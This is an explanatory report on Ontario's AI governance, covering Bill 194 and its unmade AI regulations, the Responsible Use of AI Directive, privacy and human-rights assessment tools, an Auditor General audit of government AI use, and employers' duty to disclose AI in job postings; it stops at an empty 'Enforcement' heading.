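# Ontario's AI policy: public-sector law, hiring disclosure, the Vector Institute and data centres

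## Bill 194: which public bodies it covers and which of its AI rules are in force

Ontario, Canada's most populous province, governs artificial intelligence through instruments that differ widely in legal force. A 2024 statute deals with AI in public bodies, and a directive binds the province's ministries and agencies. Since 1 January 2026, employers have had to disclose their use of AI in hiring. The province also helps fund the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, and on 30 November 2026 it published an AI Industrial Strategy and a playbook for data centres.

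Under Canada's constitution, the federal Parliament makes laws on crime, banking, telecommunications and trade across provincial borders, while the provinces make laws on hospitals, schools, municipalities and most contract and employment matters. Ontario can therefore set rules for hospitals and cities that use AI, and for most private workplaces, but only Parliament could pass a criminal ban on some use of AI.

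Ontario's rules take the form of statutes, regulations, directives or guidance. A statute is a law passed by the legislature. Even after it receives Royal Assent, the Crown's formal approval, its sections may come into force only on a later date that cabinet sets. A regulation contains detailed rules that cabinet or a minister makes under a statute. It is as binding as the statute and doesn't need a new vote in the legislature. A directive is an internal government instruction that binds ministries and provincial agencies but is not general law. Guidance is advice. For example, the ministry's *Implementation Guidance for Cyber Security Regulations* (Government of Ontario, 2026) helps organisations meet a regulation, but the regulation itself creates the duty.

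### How the bill became law

Bill 194, formally the Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024, has two parts. The first enacts the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024 (EDSTA), which covers cyber security, AI and children's digital information in public bodies. The second amends the Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act (FIPPA), which governs records and personal information in provincial institutions.

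Todd McCarthy tabled Bill 194 on 13 May 2024 as Minister of Public and Business Service Delivery and Procurement. Second reading debate began on 28 May and ended on 22 October, according to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's committee transcript (2024). The bill passed third reading and received Royal Assent on 25 November 2024, according to the law firm Fasken's *Ontario’s Public Sector Cyber Security Legislation Receives Royal Assent* (2024). The official notice in the Ontario Gazette (2024) gives the same date for Royal Assent.

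All the working sections of EDSTA (sections 1 to 16), including the AI provisions in sections 5 to 8, came into force on 29 January 2025, the date set by the Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025). Secondary sources disagree about this. Mondaq's *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* dates from before proclamation and describes the Act as not yet in force. OECM's *Ontario’s New Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act (Bill 194)* (2026), a notice from a group that negotiates purchasing agreements for public bodies, gives 1 July 2026, but only two regulations under the Act began that day. Bill 194 as a whole was partly in force from January 2025, because some of its FIPPA amendments did not take effect until 1 July 2025.

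The AI sections are in force, but no public body has any duty under them because the duties apply only as "prescribed", which in EDSTA means set out in a regulation.

### Is the body covered, and is the tool AI?

An official would check the body first. Under the Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2024), four groups are public sector entities:

- institutions under FIPPA, except the Legislative Assembly itself
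- institutions under FIPPA's municipal counterpart
- children's aid societies
- school boards

FIPPA covers ministries, many provincial agencies, public hospitals, universities and colleges. The municipal statute adds cities and towns, along with bodies such as police service boards, transit commissions and public libraries. A software company does not become a public sector entity by selling to one, but the public body's use of the software still counts, whether the system is publicly available, developed or bought by the public body, or built for it by someone else. If a city clerk drafts letters at work with a free chatbot, the city is probably "using" the system under the Act, even without a contract or purchase order.

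The Act defines an "artificial intelligence system" as a machine-based system that has an explicit or implicit objective and draws inferences from its input to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. Cabinet can add other kinds of system by regulation.

A chatbot easily meets this definition because it takes a prompt, infers a response and produces content that someone may act on. Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy regulators use a similar description in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health and Health Research* (2026) and list chatbots, AI scribes and diagnostic tools as examples.

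A scoring model usually meets the definition too. Suppose a municipality fits a statistical model to past files and uses it to estimate which housing applicants are likely to fall into arrears. The output is a prediction, and it can affect who gets a flat. The definition does not require the model to be large, recent or able to learn after deployment.

It is unclear whether some spreadsheets meet EDSTA's definition of an AI system. A formula that adds up a column, or multiplies income by a rate that a person typed in, applies a fixed rule and is better read as not inferring anything. But if an analyst copies the housing model's fitted weights into a spreadsheet, the formula does the same job as the model, and it would be odd to treat the two differently because of the file format. EDSTA does not define "infers" or exempt simple software, so such cases remain open. The answer has little practical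 effect for now, because the duties that depend on the definition have not started.

### What the AI sections can require

Sections 5 and 6 contain the duties, section 7 lets cabinet fill them in, and section 8 lets the minister set technical standards.

| Provision | What it can require | What a regulation must supply first |
|---|---|---|
| 5(2) | Information to the public about the body's use of AI | The bodies, the circumstances and the rules on what to publish |
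| 5(3) | An accountability framework for that use | The bodies, the circumstances and the rules for the framework |
| 5(4) | Steps to manage risk | The bodies, the circumstances and the steps |
| 5(5) | Use within set requirements, for instance only for specified purposes | The bodies, the circumstances and the requirements |
| 5(6) | No prohibited uses | The bodies, the circumstances and the prohibitions |
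| 6(2) | Disclosure, oversight by an individual, and further information from an individual | The bodies, the circumstances and the rules for each duty |
| 8 | Technical standards | The bodies and the standards, in a minister's regulation |

Every row depends on a regulation. The law firm Blakes' *New Ontario Bill 194 to Regulate Public Sector Use of Artificial Intelligence* likewise concluded that the AI requirements in the bill as first drafted would apply only to the bodies and circumstances that regulations specify. For section 5 to apply to all hospitals, for example, Cabinet would have to name both the hospitals and the circumstances, such as decisions about a patient's care. It would then have to write the content of most of the duties.

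Cabinet could use these wide powers to require a body to document a system through each phase of its use, name the people responsible for it, keep records of risk, and tell the public how to make inquiries. It could also exempt bodies from disclosure in specified circumstances. Section 6 would require "an individual" to provide human oversight, but that term has no fixed meaning until a regulation defines it. It might mean that a person approves each decision, or that a manager looks at monthly error rates.

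General AI duties for a hospital or a city under EDSTA have to come by regulation, because the AI part of the Act doesn't let the minister issue binding directives. Other parts let the minister issue them to public sector entities on cyber security, and to school boards and children's aid societies on digital technology for people under 18. Either kind of directive could incidentally affect an AI tool.

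Even a full set of AI regulations would have limited legal effect. EDSTA creates no offence or fine. Under section 13, a breach does not affect the validity of a decision, so a person refused a benefit could not have the refusal set aside merely because the agency had skipped a required disclosure. Section 12 rules out any new private duty of care, and section 14 gives other Acts and regulations priority where they conflict with EDSTA.

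### Whether an AI regulation exists

Cabinet appears to have made no AI regulations under the EDSTA by early December 2026. It filed its first two regulations under the Act on 23 March 2026, and the law firm Hicks Morley noted in *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026) that there was none on AI. In July, the ministry's page on the Act, Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act*, still listed only those two.

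There is no sign of a published draft either. In January 2026 the province was asking for comments on cyber security and children's data, but not AI, through Government of Ontario's *Digital Ontario*. Government of Ontario's *Using AI to better serve people in Ontario* said in August only that the province would keep consulting on "potential requirements for the broader public sector", meaning publicly funded bodies outside the ministries. OECD's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026), a catalogue entry of 9 September, said the expected benefits depended on regulations being approved.

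The AI Industrial Strategy of 30 November does not appear to change this. The Canadian Shield Institute, a policy institute, scored the strategy in *Ontario AI Industrial Strategy* (2026) and found public-trust frameworks, some still to come, but no legislative commitment to govern AI systems. McCarthy told the committee in 2024 that proposed regulations would go on the Ontario Regulatory Registry, the province's public notice site, so that is where to look for a change.

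### What the two 2026 regulations demand

Cabinet has used EDSTA's other powers to regulate cyber security. The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 51/26* (2026), in force since 1 July 2026, applies to universities, colleges, school boards, children's aid societies, the University of Ottawa Heart Institute and hospitals in Groups A, B and C (broadly, the general hospitals). It does not cover ministries or municipalities, although both are public sector entities under the Act.

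Each covered body must run a cyber security programme and name a primary contact and an alternate. Both must be employees in senior management with authority over cyber security, and the ministry's Chief Information Security Officer must have their details. The body must also complete a maturity assessment, a structured review of how well developed its defences are. The first is due within a year of the regulation first applying to the body (by 1 July 2027 for those covered from the start), though a body that did one in the preceding year may count that instead. Later assessments are due at least every two years. Within 30 business days of each assessment, the body must send the ministry a summary with an overall score and the areas for improvement.

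The body must report critical incidents sooner, as soon as reasonably practical and at most 72 hours after confirming that the incident occurred. Confirmation may come well after the attack. An incident is critical if it has affected the body's digital information or infrastructure and also meets one of four tests: significant harm to public services; a risk to public safety; major recovery work or activation of a response plan; or a significant risk to the body's reputation and public confidence.

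The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 52/26* (2026) applies to every school board and started on the same day. Before a student's personal digital information goes to the outside owner or operator of a software application, the board must give written notice. For a student under 16 the notice goes to a parent or guardian, and students aged 16 or 17 receive it themselves. It must set out:

- the specific data, the purpose and the legal authority
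- the application and the company behind it
- a contact at the board who can answer questions
- the rights of someone who believes the data has been misused

Boards must send the notice as early in the school year as is operationally feasible. An AI tutoring service that receives pupils' names and marks would require the notice, as any other such application would, but the board would not have to say that the product uses AI. The regulation does not address consent and gives parents no right to refuse.

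### A hospital buys a triage model

A Group B hospital might buy a model for its emergency department. The model would use each arriving patient's vital signs and symptoms to estimate the risk of rapid decline, then recommend the order in which to see patients.

The hospital is a public sector entity because it is an institution under FIPPA. The model is an AI system because it infers from patient data to produce a prediction and a recommendation, which affect who sees a doctor first. It makes no difference that a vendor built the model.

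No regulation prescribes the hospital or its circumstances for section 5, so EDSTA does not require it to tell the public about the model, adopt an accountability framework or take any particular step to manage risk. Section 6 also does not require it to have a nurse or physician oversee the ranking. There are no technical standards under section 8 for the model to meet and no prohibited uses to check it against. The Responsible Use of AI Directive does not bind the hospital either, because it applies to ministries and provincial agencies, though the ministry invites other organisations to use its principles.

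The cyber security duties do apply. The hospital needs its two senior contacts, and it would make sense for its maturity assessment to cover the new system. If ransomware disables the model and the emergency department has to turn ambulances away, the hospital must report the incident within 72 hours of confirming it. A model that works as built but ranks patients whose sepsis presents unusually too low could do more harm, but that failure is hard to fit into the definition of a critical cyber security incident.

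Other laws still bind the hospital, including health privacy, human rights and negligence law, but together they create no specific duty to govern the model. In October 2026, FPT Privacy Regulators' *Canada’s federal, provincial, and territorial privacy commissioners and ombuds* (2026) urged governments to require by law that everyone who develops, procures or uses AI in health care set up an effective governance and accountability framework. Cabinet could already use section 5(3) to impose a similar requirement on Ontario's hospitals.

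### The case against leaving it to regulation, and the government's reply

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC), an independent officer who oversees privacy and access law, objected before passage that the bill left basic values to regulation. In its *Written Submission on Bill 194* (2024), the IPC accepted that leaving detail to regulation is "understandable in a rapidly changing environment". But it wanted the statute itself to require that public sector AI be valid and reliable, safe, protective of privacy, transparent, accountable and affirming of human rights, with stricter oversight for riskier systems. It also wanted the Act to list banned uses, and pointed to the European Union's bans on social scoring and on predicting crime solely from a person's profile.

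The IPC's other main objection was to oversight. The bill left the government to check compliance with its own rules, with no enforcement provision and no consequence for a breach, which the IPC called a "self-governing model". The IPC asked for wording to confirm its existing powers over the bodies covered, a duty to consult the public before making regulations, publication of the minister's directives and whistleblower protection. The Ontario Chamber of Commerce also found that the bill lacked meaningful enforcement, and suggested an independent regulator, possibly the IPC.

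The minister, McCarthy, defended the design at the committee hearing on 14 November 2024, pointing first to the safeguards around regulation-making: publication on the Regulatory Registry, co-operation with the IPC, and a minister answerable to the legislature. Chris Glover, an opposition member, then objected that the bill used the word "regulation" 52 times and "transparency" once, and asked why the ministry would make its policy decisions behind closed doors. McCarthy answered that AI and cyber attacks change so quickly that government has to be "nimble and agile", and that regulation-making powers would help it keep up. The OECD entry makes the same case more generally, saying that enabling legislation gives a durable base while requirements change with the technology.

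The flexibility argument is sound for technical standards and reporting forms, as Commissioner Patricia Kosseim conceded to the committee, but it is much weaker for prohibitions. A ban on social scoring by public bodies is unlikely to need frequent revision, and the bill could have included a short list of bans and let cabinet extend it. Minister McCarthy told the committee that the framework included provisions for the commissioner to oversee how the regulations were implemented, but EDSTA as enacted does not mention the commissioner. The IPC keeps its powers under the privacy statutes, so it can look into how a hospital handles personal information in an AI system, but EDSTA gives it no role in judging whether the hospital has an adequate accountability framework. The Act also contains no purpose clause, AI principles, banned uses, consultation duty or whistleblower protection.

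The two regulations the government did make are its best evidence that this method can produce binding rules at a reasonable speed. It consulted on them publicly and filed them within 14 months of the Act's commencement. It has made none for AI in more than 22 months. The minister, McCarthy, never promised any, and told the committee that the bill was "setting the stage for potential future regulation of AI".

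## How a public body assesses and approves an AI system

Cabinet has made no AI regulation under EDSTA, so an official who wants to buy an AI system has to look elsewhere for the rules. Suppose a ministry wants software that reads housing benefit applications, estimates which applicants are ineligible and passes the doubtful files to staff. The ministry must follow both the Responsible Use of AI Directive and FIPPA. A university buying the same software must follow FIPPA but not the Directive. A city is bound by neither and must instead follow the municipal privacy statute.

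| Step in the purchase | Instrument | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Justify the use, assess risk, get approval | The Directive | Ministries and provincial agencies |
| Collect personal information | FIPPA's privacy impact assessment | FIPPA institutions, not municipalities |
| Check for discrimination | Human Rights Code, with a voluntary assessment tool | The Code binds public and private bodies; the tool binds nobody |
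| Test the system and settle the contract | Privacy law, plus the IPC and OHRC principles | The law binds; the principles are guidance |
| Tell the public | The Directive | Ministries and provincial agencies |
| Report a privacy breach | FIPPA | FIPPA institutions |
| Retire the system | Mainly the IPC and OHRC principles | Guidance only |

### The Trustworthy AI Framework

The Directive is part of the wider Trustworthy AI Framework, on which the province consulted the public from 7 May to 4 June 2021. The Government of Ontario's *Consultation* lists three draft commitments: no AI in secret, AI use that Ontarians can trust, and AI that serves all Ontarians. Respondents ranked a set of rights against biased systems, such as the rights to contest a result and to opt out, first among possible actions on transparency. They also wanted the government to consider banning AI in some cases where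 vulnerable people face extremely high risk.

The three commitments remain as "priorities", but they are weaker. Under the 2021 draft, people would have had a right to contest mistaken decisions and a choice of alternative processes. The Government of Ontario's *Ontario’s Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* now promises a clear understanding of how and when government uses AI, work to prevent risks, and processes "to learn more about decisions made with the use of AI", rather than a right to contest them.

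The Government of Ontario now describes the framework as an umbrella over EDSTA, the Directive and a public inventory of AI uses. The framework imposes no duties of its own, so the ministry buying the benefit software would start with the Directive.

### Risk assessment and approval

The Government of Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive* took effect on 1 December 2024. It applies whenever a ministry or provincial agency seeks to use AI to develop or deliver a policy, programme or service, or to make decisions for one. Free public tools count, as do systems that the body builds or buys. The ministry must then:

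1. document the problem and determine whether using AI is justified
2. identify the risks
3. assess them and set a risk level
4. apply controls in proportion to that level
5. monitor the system and keep the assessment current

For the benefit software, the ministry would have to explain why it needs a predictive model when a simple eligibility rule or more caseworkers might be enough. The risks would include wrongly flagging people with irregular incomes. But the Directive contains no risk scale, list of banned uses or threshold at which a project must stop, and leaves such detail to operational policies and guidance. The ministry must also carry out separate privacy and security assessments.

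The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes the approval process. The ministry fills in an AI Workbook, a form used to check the project against the Directive. An AI Executive Steering Committee reviews and endorses the project, and a council of senior information technology executives approves it. The process also calls for tracking projects after endorsement, but at the time of the audit the responsible ministry had not yet set roles, guidelines or timelines for this. That is a serious gap for a benefits model, because its errors may show up only after it has processed real applications for some months.

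Provincial agencies set up their own approval process, based on risk level. They must keep records of their risk assessments and controls, which the Directive does not explicitly require of ministries. Ministries must document the problem and report their AI uses and risks every year to the Ministry of Public and Business Service Delivery and Procurement.

Deputy ministers and agency heads must ensure that their organisations follow the Directive, and every employee must follow it too. The Chief Information Security Officer can stop an activity that poses an imminent and significant security risk, but nobody has an equivalent express power to stop a system for being inaccurate or discriminatory. In exceptional circumstances, Management Board of Cabinet, a committee of ministers, can exempt a body from all or part of the Directive. Officials must review the Directive at least every two years,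 so the first review is due about now.

### The privacy impact assessment

FIPPA adds a duty with the force of statute. Since 1 July 2025, when the relevant Bill 194 amendments took effect, an institution must prepare a written privacy impact assessment before it collects personal information, unless a regulation provides otherwise. The assessment has to cover:

- the purpose of the collection, why the information is necessary and the legal authority for it
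- the types of information, their sources and how the institution will use or disclose them
- the positions of the people who will have access, and any limits on that access
- how long the institution will keep the information
- the safeguards, the risks to individuals and the steps to reduce those risks

The institution must take those steps before collection starts, and update the assessment before any significant change in how it uses or discloses the information. The duty isn't specific to AI. It applies to the benefit software because the software collects applicants' details, and it would apply equally to a paper form. It is less clear whether the duty applies if the ministry only runs a model over files it gathered before July 2025.

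The same amendments require an institution to tell the IPC and the people affected when it's reasonable to believe that a theft, loss or unauthorised use or disclosure creates a real risk of significant harm to an individual. The IPC can review an institution's information practices after a complaint, or on its own initiative if it has reason to suspect a breach of the rules, and can order the institution to change or stop a practice. Whistleblowers can go to the IPC in confidence.

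Bill 194 did not make the same changes to the municipal statute. Its amendments therefore do not require a city, police service board or school board to write a privacy impact assessment, though it would be wise to write one. In hospitals, a separate health privacy statute governs most patient information, so the new FIPPA assessment would not cover the patient data in a triage model.

### What the IPC and OHRC expect

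On 21 January 2026 the IPC and the Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC), which issues policy on the province's Human Rights Code, jointly published *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It sets out six equally weighted principles for all public institutions, including the cities and hospitals that the Directive leaves out.

| Principle | What an institution should be able to show |
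|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Objective evidence, to independent testing standards, that the system does its job where staff will use it and for Ontario's diverse communities, with regular checks after launch |
| Safe | Monitoring for harm to people's health, economic security and rights; strong cyber security; a new assessment for each new use |
| Privacy protective | Legal authority for the data, no more personal information than the purpose needs, and notice to the people concerned |
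| Human rights affirming | Active steps to find and correct discrimination in the data and the results, including harm from treating different groups identically |
| Transparent | A plain-language public account of the system, notice to people dealing with it, and records good enough to explain how and why it produced an output |
| Accountable | A designated person who can pause or retire the system, impact assessments at the outset, a route for challenges and protection for whistleblowers |

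The privacy principle also covers automated decisions. People should have at least a right of review where the risk is not high, and should be able to choose a human decision-maker where a high-risk automated process could materially affect their well-being. An applicant for the housing benefit might well qualify for that choice, but the Directive contains no similar provision.

The two bodies compared the documents point by point in a letter to the Secretary of Cabinet, the head of the public service. The IPC and OHRC's *IPC-OHRC Principles and the OPS AI Directive* (2026) presents the principles as a complement to the Directive, but the differences matter to a buyer. For example, a system should work "as intended and expected" under the Directive, while under the principles the institution should verify this independently instead of relying on the vendor's assurances.

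The principles are not law, but an article on Mondaq points out that they may still matter in a dispute because the two bodies intend to assess organisations' use of AI against them. No institution can carry out the part of the accountability principle that calls for an independent body able to enforce all six principles, and no Ontario body has that authority.

Global News' *Ontario watchdogs release strategy for ‘responsible’ use of artificial intelligence* described the move as "leapfrogging" the government's years of work on a framework. Teresa Scassa, the law professor who chairs the province's AI expert working group, wrote that the principles fill a gap left by provincial delay. Local bodies can adopt such guidance as policy. The Hamilton Police Service Board, for example, cites both the principles and the Directive in its AI policy.

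### The human rights impact assessment

A buyer applying the human rights principle can test an AI system for discrimination with a tool that the Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC) and the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) released on 6 November 2024. The LCO recommends law reforms but cannot enact them. The OHRC's *OHRC and LCO release new tool to help organizations assess AI technologies* (2024) describes the tool as step-by-step and the first of its kind based on Canadian human rights law. According to the LCO, most earlier AI assessments drew on American or European law or on general ethical norms, and many covered privacy and security but overlooked discrimination.

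The first part of the tool covers the system's purpose, whether it carries a high risk to human rights, whether it treats groups differently, whether the law permits that difference, and whether the system allows for accommodation of people's needs. The second part covers remedies, including internal review, data quality, consultation and testing. When assessing the benefit software, the ministry might find that the model flags applicants with disabilities more often because their income records have gaps. It would then have to justify the difference or fix it.

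No Canadian law specifically required an AI impact assessment when the Law Commission of Ontario (2025) described the tool's origins. Skipping the assessment is therefore lawful, but the Human Rights Code's ban on discrimination still applies, and a public body that skips the assessment may learn of discrimination only from a complaint.

### Telling the public, and retiring the system

Once the software is running, the Directive requires disclosure when the public interacts directly with a service that uses AI, or when AI is involved in a decision directly affecting a member of the public. The benefit software meets the second condition even if a caseworker makes the final decision. The ministry must disclose its use of AI as part of the programme and give people an accessible way to ask about it.

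This disclosure is to the public at large. One of the Directive's principles promises "meaningful explanations of decisions", but its requirements do not oblige the ministry to tell an applicant that the model flagged her file, or why. The Directive also creates no new way to have a decision reviewed, so a refused applicant has only the existing appeal routes.

Ministries must also help to publish a list of AI uses. The Government of Ontario's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) use cases in the Ontario Public Service* gives each system's name, ministry, description, launch date, capabilities, users and data, and whether it acts autonomously or has a human in the loop. The fields do not include the risk level, the vendor or the result of any assessment. The entry for the government's own generative AI assistant describes the human in the loop as someone who "inputs a prompt and interprets the output".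 That would be true of almost any chatbot user, so the entry reveals little about oversight.

The Directive covers decommissioning only briefly. Its introduction mentions it, but its definition of the AI life cycle ends with operation and monitoring. The IPC and OHRC principles treat decommissioning as a separate stage. An institution should switch off a system that has become unsafe, review the harm, and keep the data and past outputs for as long as the law requires, so it can explain old decisions. For the benefit software, that would mean keeping enough to answer an appeal from someone the model flagged in its last week of use.

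### McMaster University and the exam-proctoring vendor

An IPC investigation that ended in February 2024 shows how a purchase contract can be flawed. McMaster University used two Respondus products for online exams. One locked down the student's browser. The other recorded students by webcam and microphone and used AI to flag possible signs of cheating, which the instructor could review.

The IPC accepted that McMaster had legal authority to hold and supervise exams, and that it needed the information to do so. But it found that the university had not given students adequate notice that it was collecting their information. It also found that the contract did not protect that information well enough, because Respondus could use it to improve its own products without the students' consent, which FIPPA did not allow.

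The IPC recommended better notice and an end to the vendor's use of student data for its own purposes without consent. It also proposed AI-specific guardrails, including an algorithmic impact assessment, consultation with students, a way to opt out and strong human oversight. The McMaster case predates the July 2025 amendments. A university in the same position today would need a written assessment before collecting the data, which should reveal the vendor's own purposes if the university answers honestly about how the information would be used.

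### What the Auditor General found

The Auditor General's audit, dated 12 May 2026, covered January to November 2025. It tested how the government chose and controlled AI systems, and looked separately at a purchase for the health sector.

Much of the AI use the auditors found had never gone through an approval process. Between April and August 2025, about 12,000 public servants visited some 400 AI websites, and 244 of them scored five or lower out of ten on a Microsoft security tool. Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only approved generative AI site, accounted for about 6% of staff use of generative AI sites. Only 1,800 of 55,000 staff had completed the optional training course.

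These figures measure only exposure, because the ministry could see which sites staff visited but not what they uploaded. Nobody knows how much personal information leaked, if any. The Copilot figure also looks worse than the government's account. In internal presentations that Global News obtained, the government reported that more than 15,000 civil servants used Copilot each week and claimed the highest use in Canada. Both can be true, since thousands of people may use Copilot, the approved tool, but use other tools far more. Global News also reported that the government banned chatbots such as ChatGPT in most cases. The audit suggests that staff either didn't know of such limits or didn't follow them.

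The auditors also examined the Document Verification Service, which uses facial recognition to check the identity of people registering for online government services. A 2022 vendor test had 214 participants, which the vendor said in its report was too few. A 2023 test of the defence against fake faces covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The ministry did not challenge these limits and had no plan for more representative testing.

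The Directive's published text requires AI systems to be valid and non-discriminatory. According to the Auditor General, the Directive also requires training and testing on representative data, but that requirement does not appear in the published text. It probably comes from the guidance under the Directive, so a buyer who reads only the Directive could miss it.

The purchase for the health sector concerned AI scribes, which listen to a medical appointment and draft the notes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors from which health providers could buy. It had given every bidder the same two simulated consultations to transcribe, and medical professionals checked the results:

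- nine of the 20 approved systems invented information, such as a referral that nobody had mentioned
- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed
- 17 missed key details about mental health in at least one of the two tests

Bidders needed 371 of 530 points. Accuracy of the notes was worth 20 points and a domestic presence in Ontario was worth 159, so a vendor with zero for accuracy, security controls and bias controls could still have passed with 407. Supply Ontario also let vendors produce their notes offline, and it approved 11 vendors that had supplied no outside security audit or certification.

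OntarioMD, which helped run the purchase, issued guidance telling doctors to review the notes, but the scribes did not require them to confirm that they had. Health providers can also buy from vendors outside the approved list. The auditors describe a hospital breach in September 2024, before that list existed, in which a former staff member's unapproved transcription tool recorded a discussion of patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff.

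The ministry accepted all five recommendations addressed to it. It reported that it had blocked high-risk AI sites, raised Copilot use to about 23,000 people a month, and added more diverse users and an in-person alternative to the identity service. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores and to require bias test results in future, but refused to give security, accuracy and bias more weight. Minimum scores would close the worst loophole, though a system that barely passed on accuracy could still win on points for local presence. The Auditor General has not verified any of these replies and will review them in a two-year follow-up.

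### The Law Commission's case for binding law

The LCO has argued for regulation since well before EDSTA. In its 2021 paper *Regulating AI*, it urged governments to act before automated decision-making became widespread in public institutions (Canadian Lawyer, *Law Commission of Ontario’s 2nd report in project on automated decision making*). *Accountable AI*, published in 2022, made 19 recommendations (Law Times, *Report includes 19 recommendations to address 'bias' in Ontario government AI systems*). When Bill 194 appeared, the LCO told Law360 that the bill should protect human rights and procedural fairness as well as privacy, and should set out principles for trustworthy AI in its own text.

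The Law Commission of Ontario published its latest report, *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), on 22 October. Ryan Fritsch, who led the project, had already described "a huge hole in the legislation" over courts and police in Law360 Canada's *Law Commission of Ontario seeking answers on use of AI in*. EDSTA's definition of a public sector entity includes municipal police boards, so the problem for them is more a lack of rules than a lack of coverage. Police forces are adopting facial recognition, video analytics, predictive tools and AI-assisted reports, according to CBA National's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026).

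The report makes 29 recommendations, which the Law Commission of Ontario groups under six aims. The province would adopt a framework for AI in criminal justice, pass a statute with baseline requirements, and sort uses by risk. It would also create a public registry of systems, standard risk assessments and a dedicated supervisory body. In the meantime, existing police oversight bodies would take on extra work. New rules would govern AI-generated or AI-enhanced evidence, and these would need federal co-operation because Ottawa shares jurisdiction. The last group of recommendations is meant to give accused people the means to challenge AI systems used against them.

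The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) mainly argues that courts cannot assess AI systems case by case. A criminal trial may depend on a few technical facts, and a ruling on one facial recognition match settles little about how a police force should buy or test the software. Law360 Canada's *Ontario urged to regulate AI use in criminal justice sector* reports the LCO's warning that inaction would expose people to more police surveillance and privacy violations.

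The government's general answer, which it also gave for Bill 194, is that flexible instruments can keep up with the technology. The audit weakens that answer because the Directive was a flexible instrument and the province's own ministry did not fully follow it. But a statute could fail in the same way if nobody supervised it, so the supervisory body is the most important of the LCO's proposals. Officials from the Attorney General's and Solicitor General's ministries sat on the LCO project's advisory committee, but that does not commit the government to anything, and the project page records no government response to the recommendations.

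## What employers and lawyers must disclose or certify about AI

Since 1 January 2026, private employers in Ontario that use AI to screen, assess or select applicants have had to disclose this in the job posting. The requirement is in section 8.4 of the Employment Standards Act, 2000 (ESA), which sets minimum conditions for most workplaces. The Working for Workers Four Act, 2024 (Bill 149) added it in a new part on job postings. Cabinet has not yet imposed a binding AI duty on hospitals or cities under EDSTA. Lawyers in civil cases must certify that the authorities in their written arguments are authentic, whether or not they used AI.

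### When a job posting needs an AI statement

An employer owes the statement if it meets four tests, which it can take in this order:

1. It has 25 or more employees on the day it posts the job.
2. The posting is a "publicly advertised job posting".
3. The tool is "artificial intelligence".
4. The employer, or a recruiter acting for it, uses the tool to screen, assess or select applicants for the position.

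The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 476/24* (2024) sets out the size threshold and both definitions. The labour ministry's guide, *Requirements related to publicly advertised job postings*, explains how the ministry interprets them.

Under the first test, each person counts as one employee, even someone who works one shift a week. The count covers every Ontario location and includes staff on leave, on strike or on lay-off. In the ministry's example, an employer with three sandwich shops of 12 employees each has 36 employees. Workers from a temporary help agency count towards the agency's total, not the client's. The Crown and its agencies are exempt whatever their size, so a ministry that ranks applicants with AI does not have to give them this statement. A city would not normally be exempt, because voters choose its council.

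A posting is publicly advertised if it is external and the employer, or someone acting for it, advertises it to the general public in any way. The definition excludes help-wanted signs and recruitment campaigns that name no specific position, jobs open only to existing employees, and jobs done entirely outside Ontario. A job split between Ontario and elsewhere counts only if the work elsewhere continues the Ontario work.

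The definition of AI is much the same as EDSTA's, so a tool counts as AI only if it infers something from its input. The ministry says the definition covers systems "ranging from simple to complex", and that whether a particular tool qualifies depends on the facts.

The fourth test has the least guidance, since neither the regulation nor the guide defines "screen", "assess" or "select". The guide describes "preliminary screening" as a step that filters the pool to find the most qualified candidates, but only to explain what doesn't count as an interview. On any reading, "screen" covers software that sorts résumés but not software that only books interview times. A tool that transcribes an interview and drafts a summary for the hiring manager is harder to classify, because the summary may influence the manager's view of a candidate without scoring anyone.

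### Three employers

Suppose a firm with 40 employees advertises for a bookkeeper on a public job site and uses software to rank the résumés by how well each applicant is likely to do. The firm meets all four tests, so it must disclose the software. This applies even if a manager reads every résumé, because the duty depends on the use of the tool, not on who makes the final choice. The firm is also responsible for the statement if a recruiting company runs the software for it.

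The same firm might instead use a filter that sets aside any résumé without the words "accounts payable". A person typed in that rule, so the filter probably doesn't infer anything and probably falls outside the definition. That would change if the filter used a language model to look for similar phrases, or had learned from past hires which words to favour. An employer that doesn't know how the product works should ask the vendor, and if it can't get a clear answer, disclosing is safer.

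A firm with 24 employees does not have to disclose that it uses AI in hiring, even if its software rejects applicants without anyone looking at their résumés. The Human Rights Code's ban on discrimination still applies to it. Employees on parental leave count toward the 25-employee threshold, so a firm with 24 people at work and one on leave meets it.

### The statement and the records

The 40-person firm could comply with one sentence: "We use artificial intelligence to screen and assess applicants for this position." The ministry does not expect a description of the system or how the employer uses it. A rejected applicant who read that sentence would not know which product ranked her, what information it used, whether anyone had tested it for bias, or whether a person opened her résumé. A vaguer sentence such as "we may use AI in hiring" is riskier for the employer because it does not disclose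 that the employer uses AI for this job.

Sources differ on whether the statement must also appear in the application form. Canada Employment & Human Rights Law's *Ontario's new AI rules for job postings in 2026* (2025), a law-firm summary, tells employers to include it in both. The Government of Ontario guide calls for it only in the posting, although the guide mentions application forms when it explains the ban on requiring Canadian experience. That ban, in section 8.3 of the Act, expressly covers "any associated application form", as quoted in Mondaq's *Employment update*. The posting alone therefore appears to be enough. But the ministry treats relevant material that a posting links to as part of the posting, so the posting and the form can be hard to separate online, and repeating the statement on the form takes little effort.

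The employer must keep a copy of the posting and any application form for three years after the public loses access to the posting. If the employer revises the posting while it is up, it must keep each version. It must also keep copies of linked pages, which is easy to overlook when the linked careers page changes every few months.

### Enforcement

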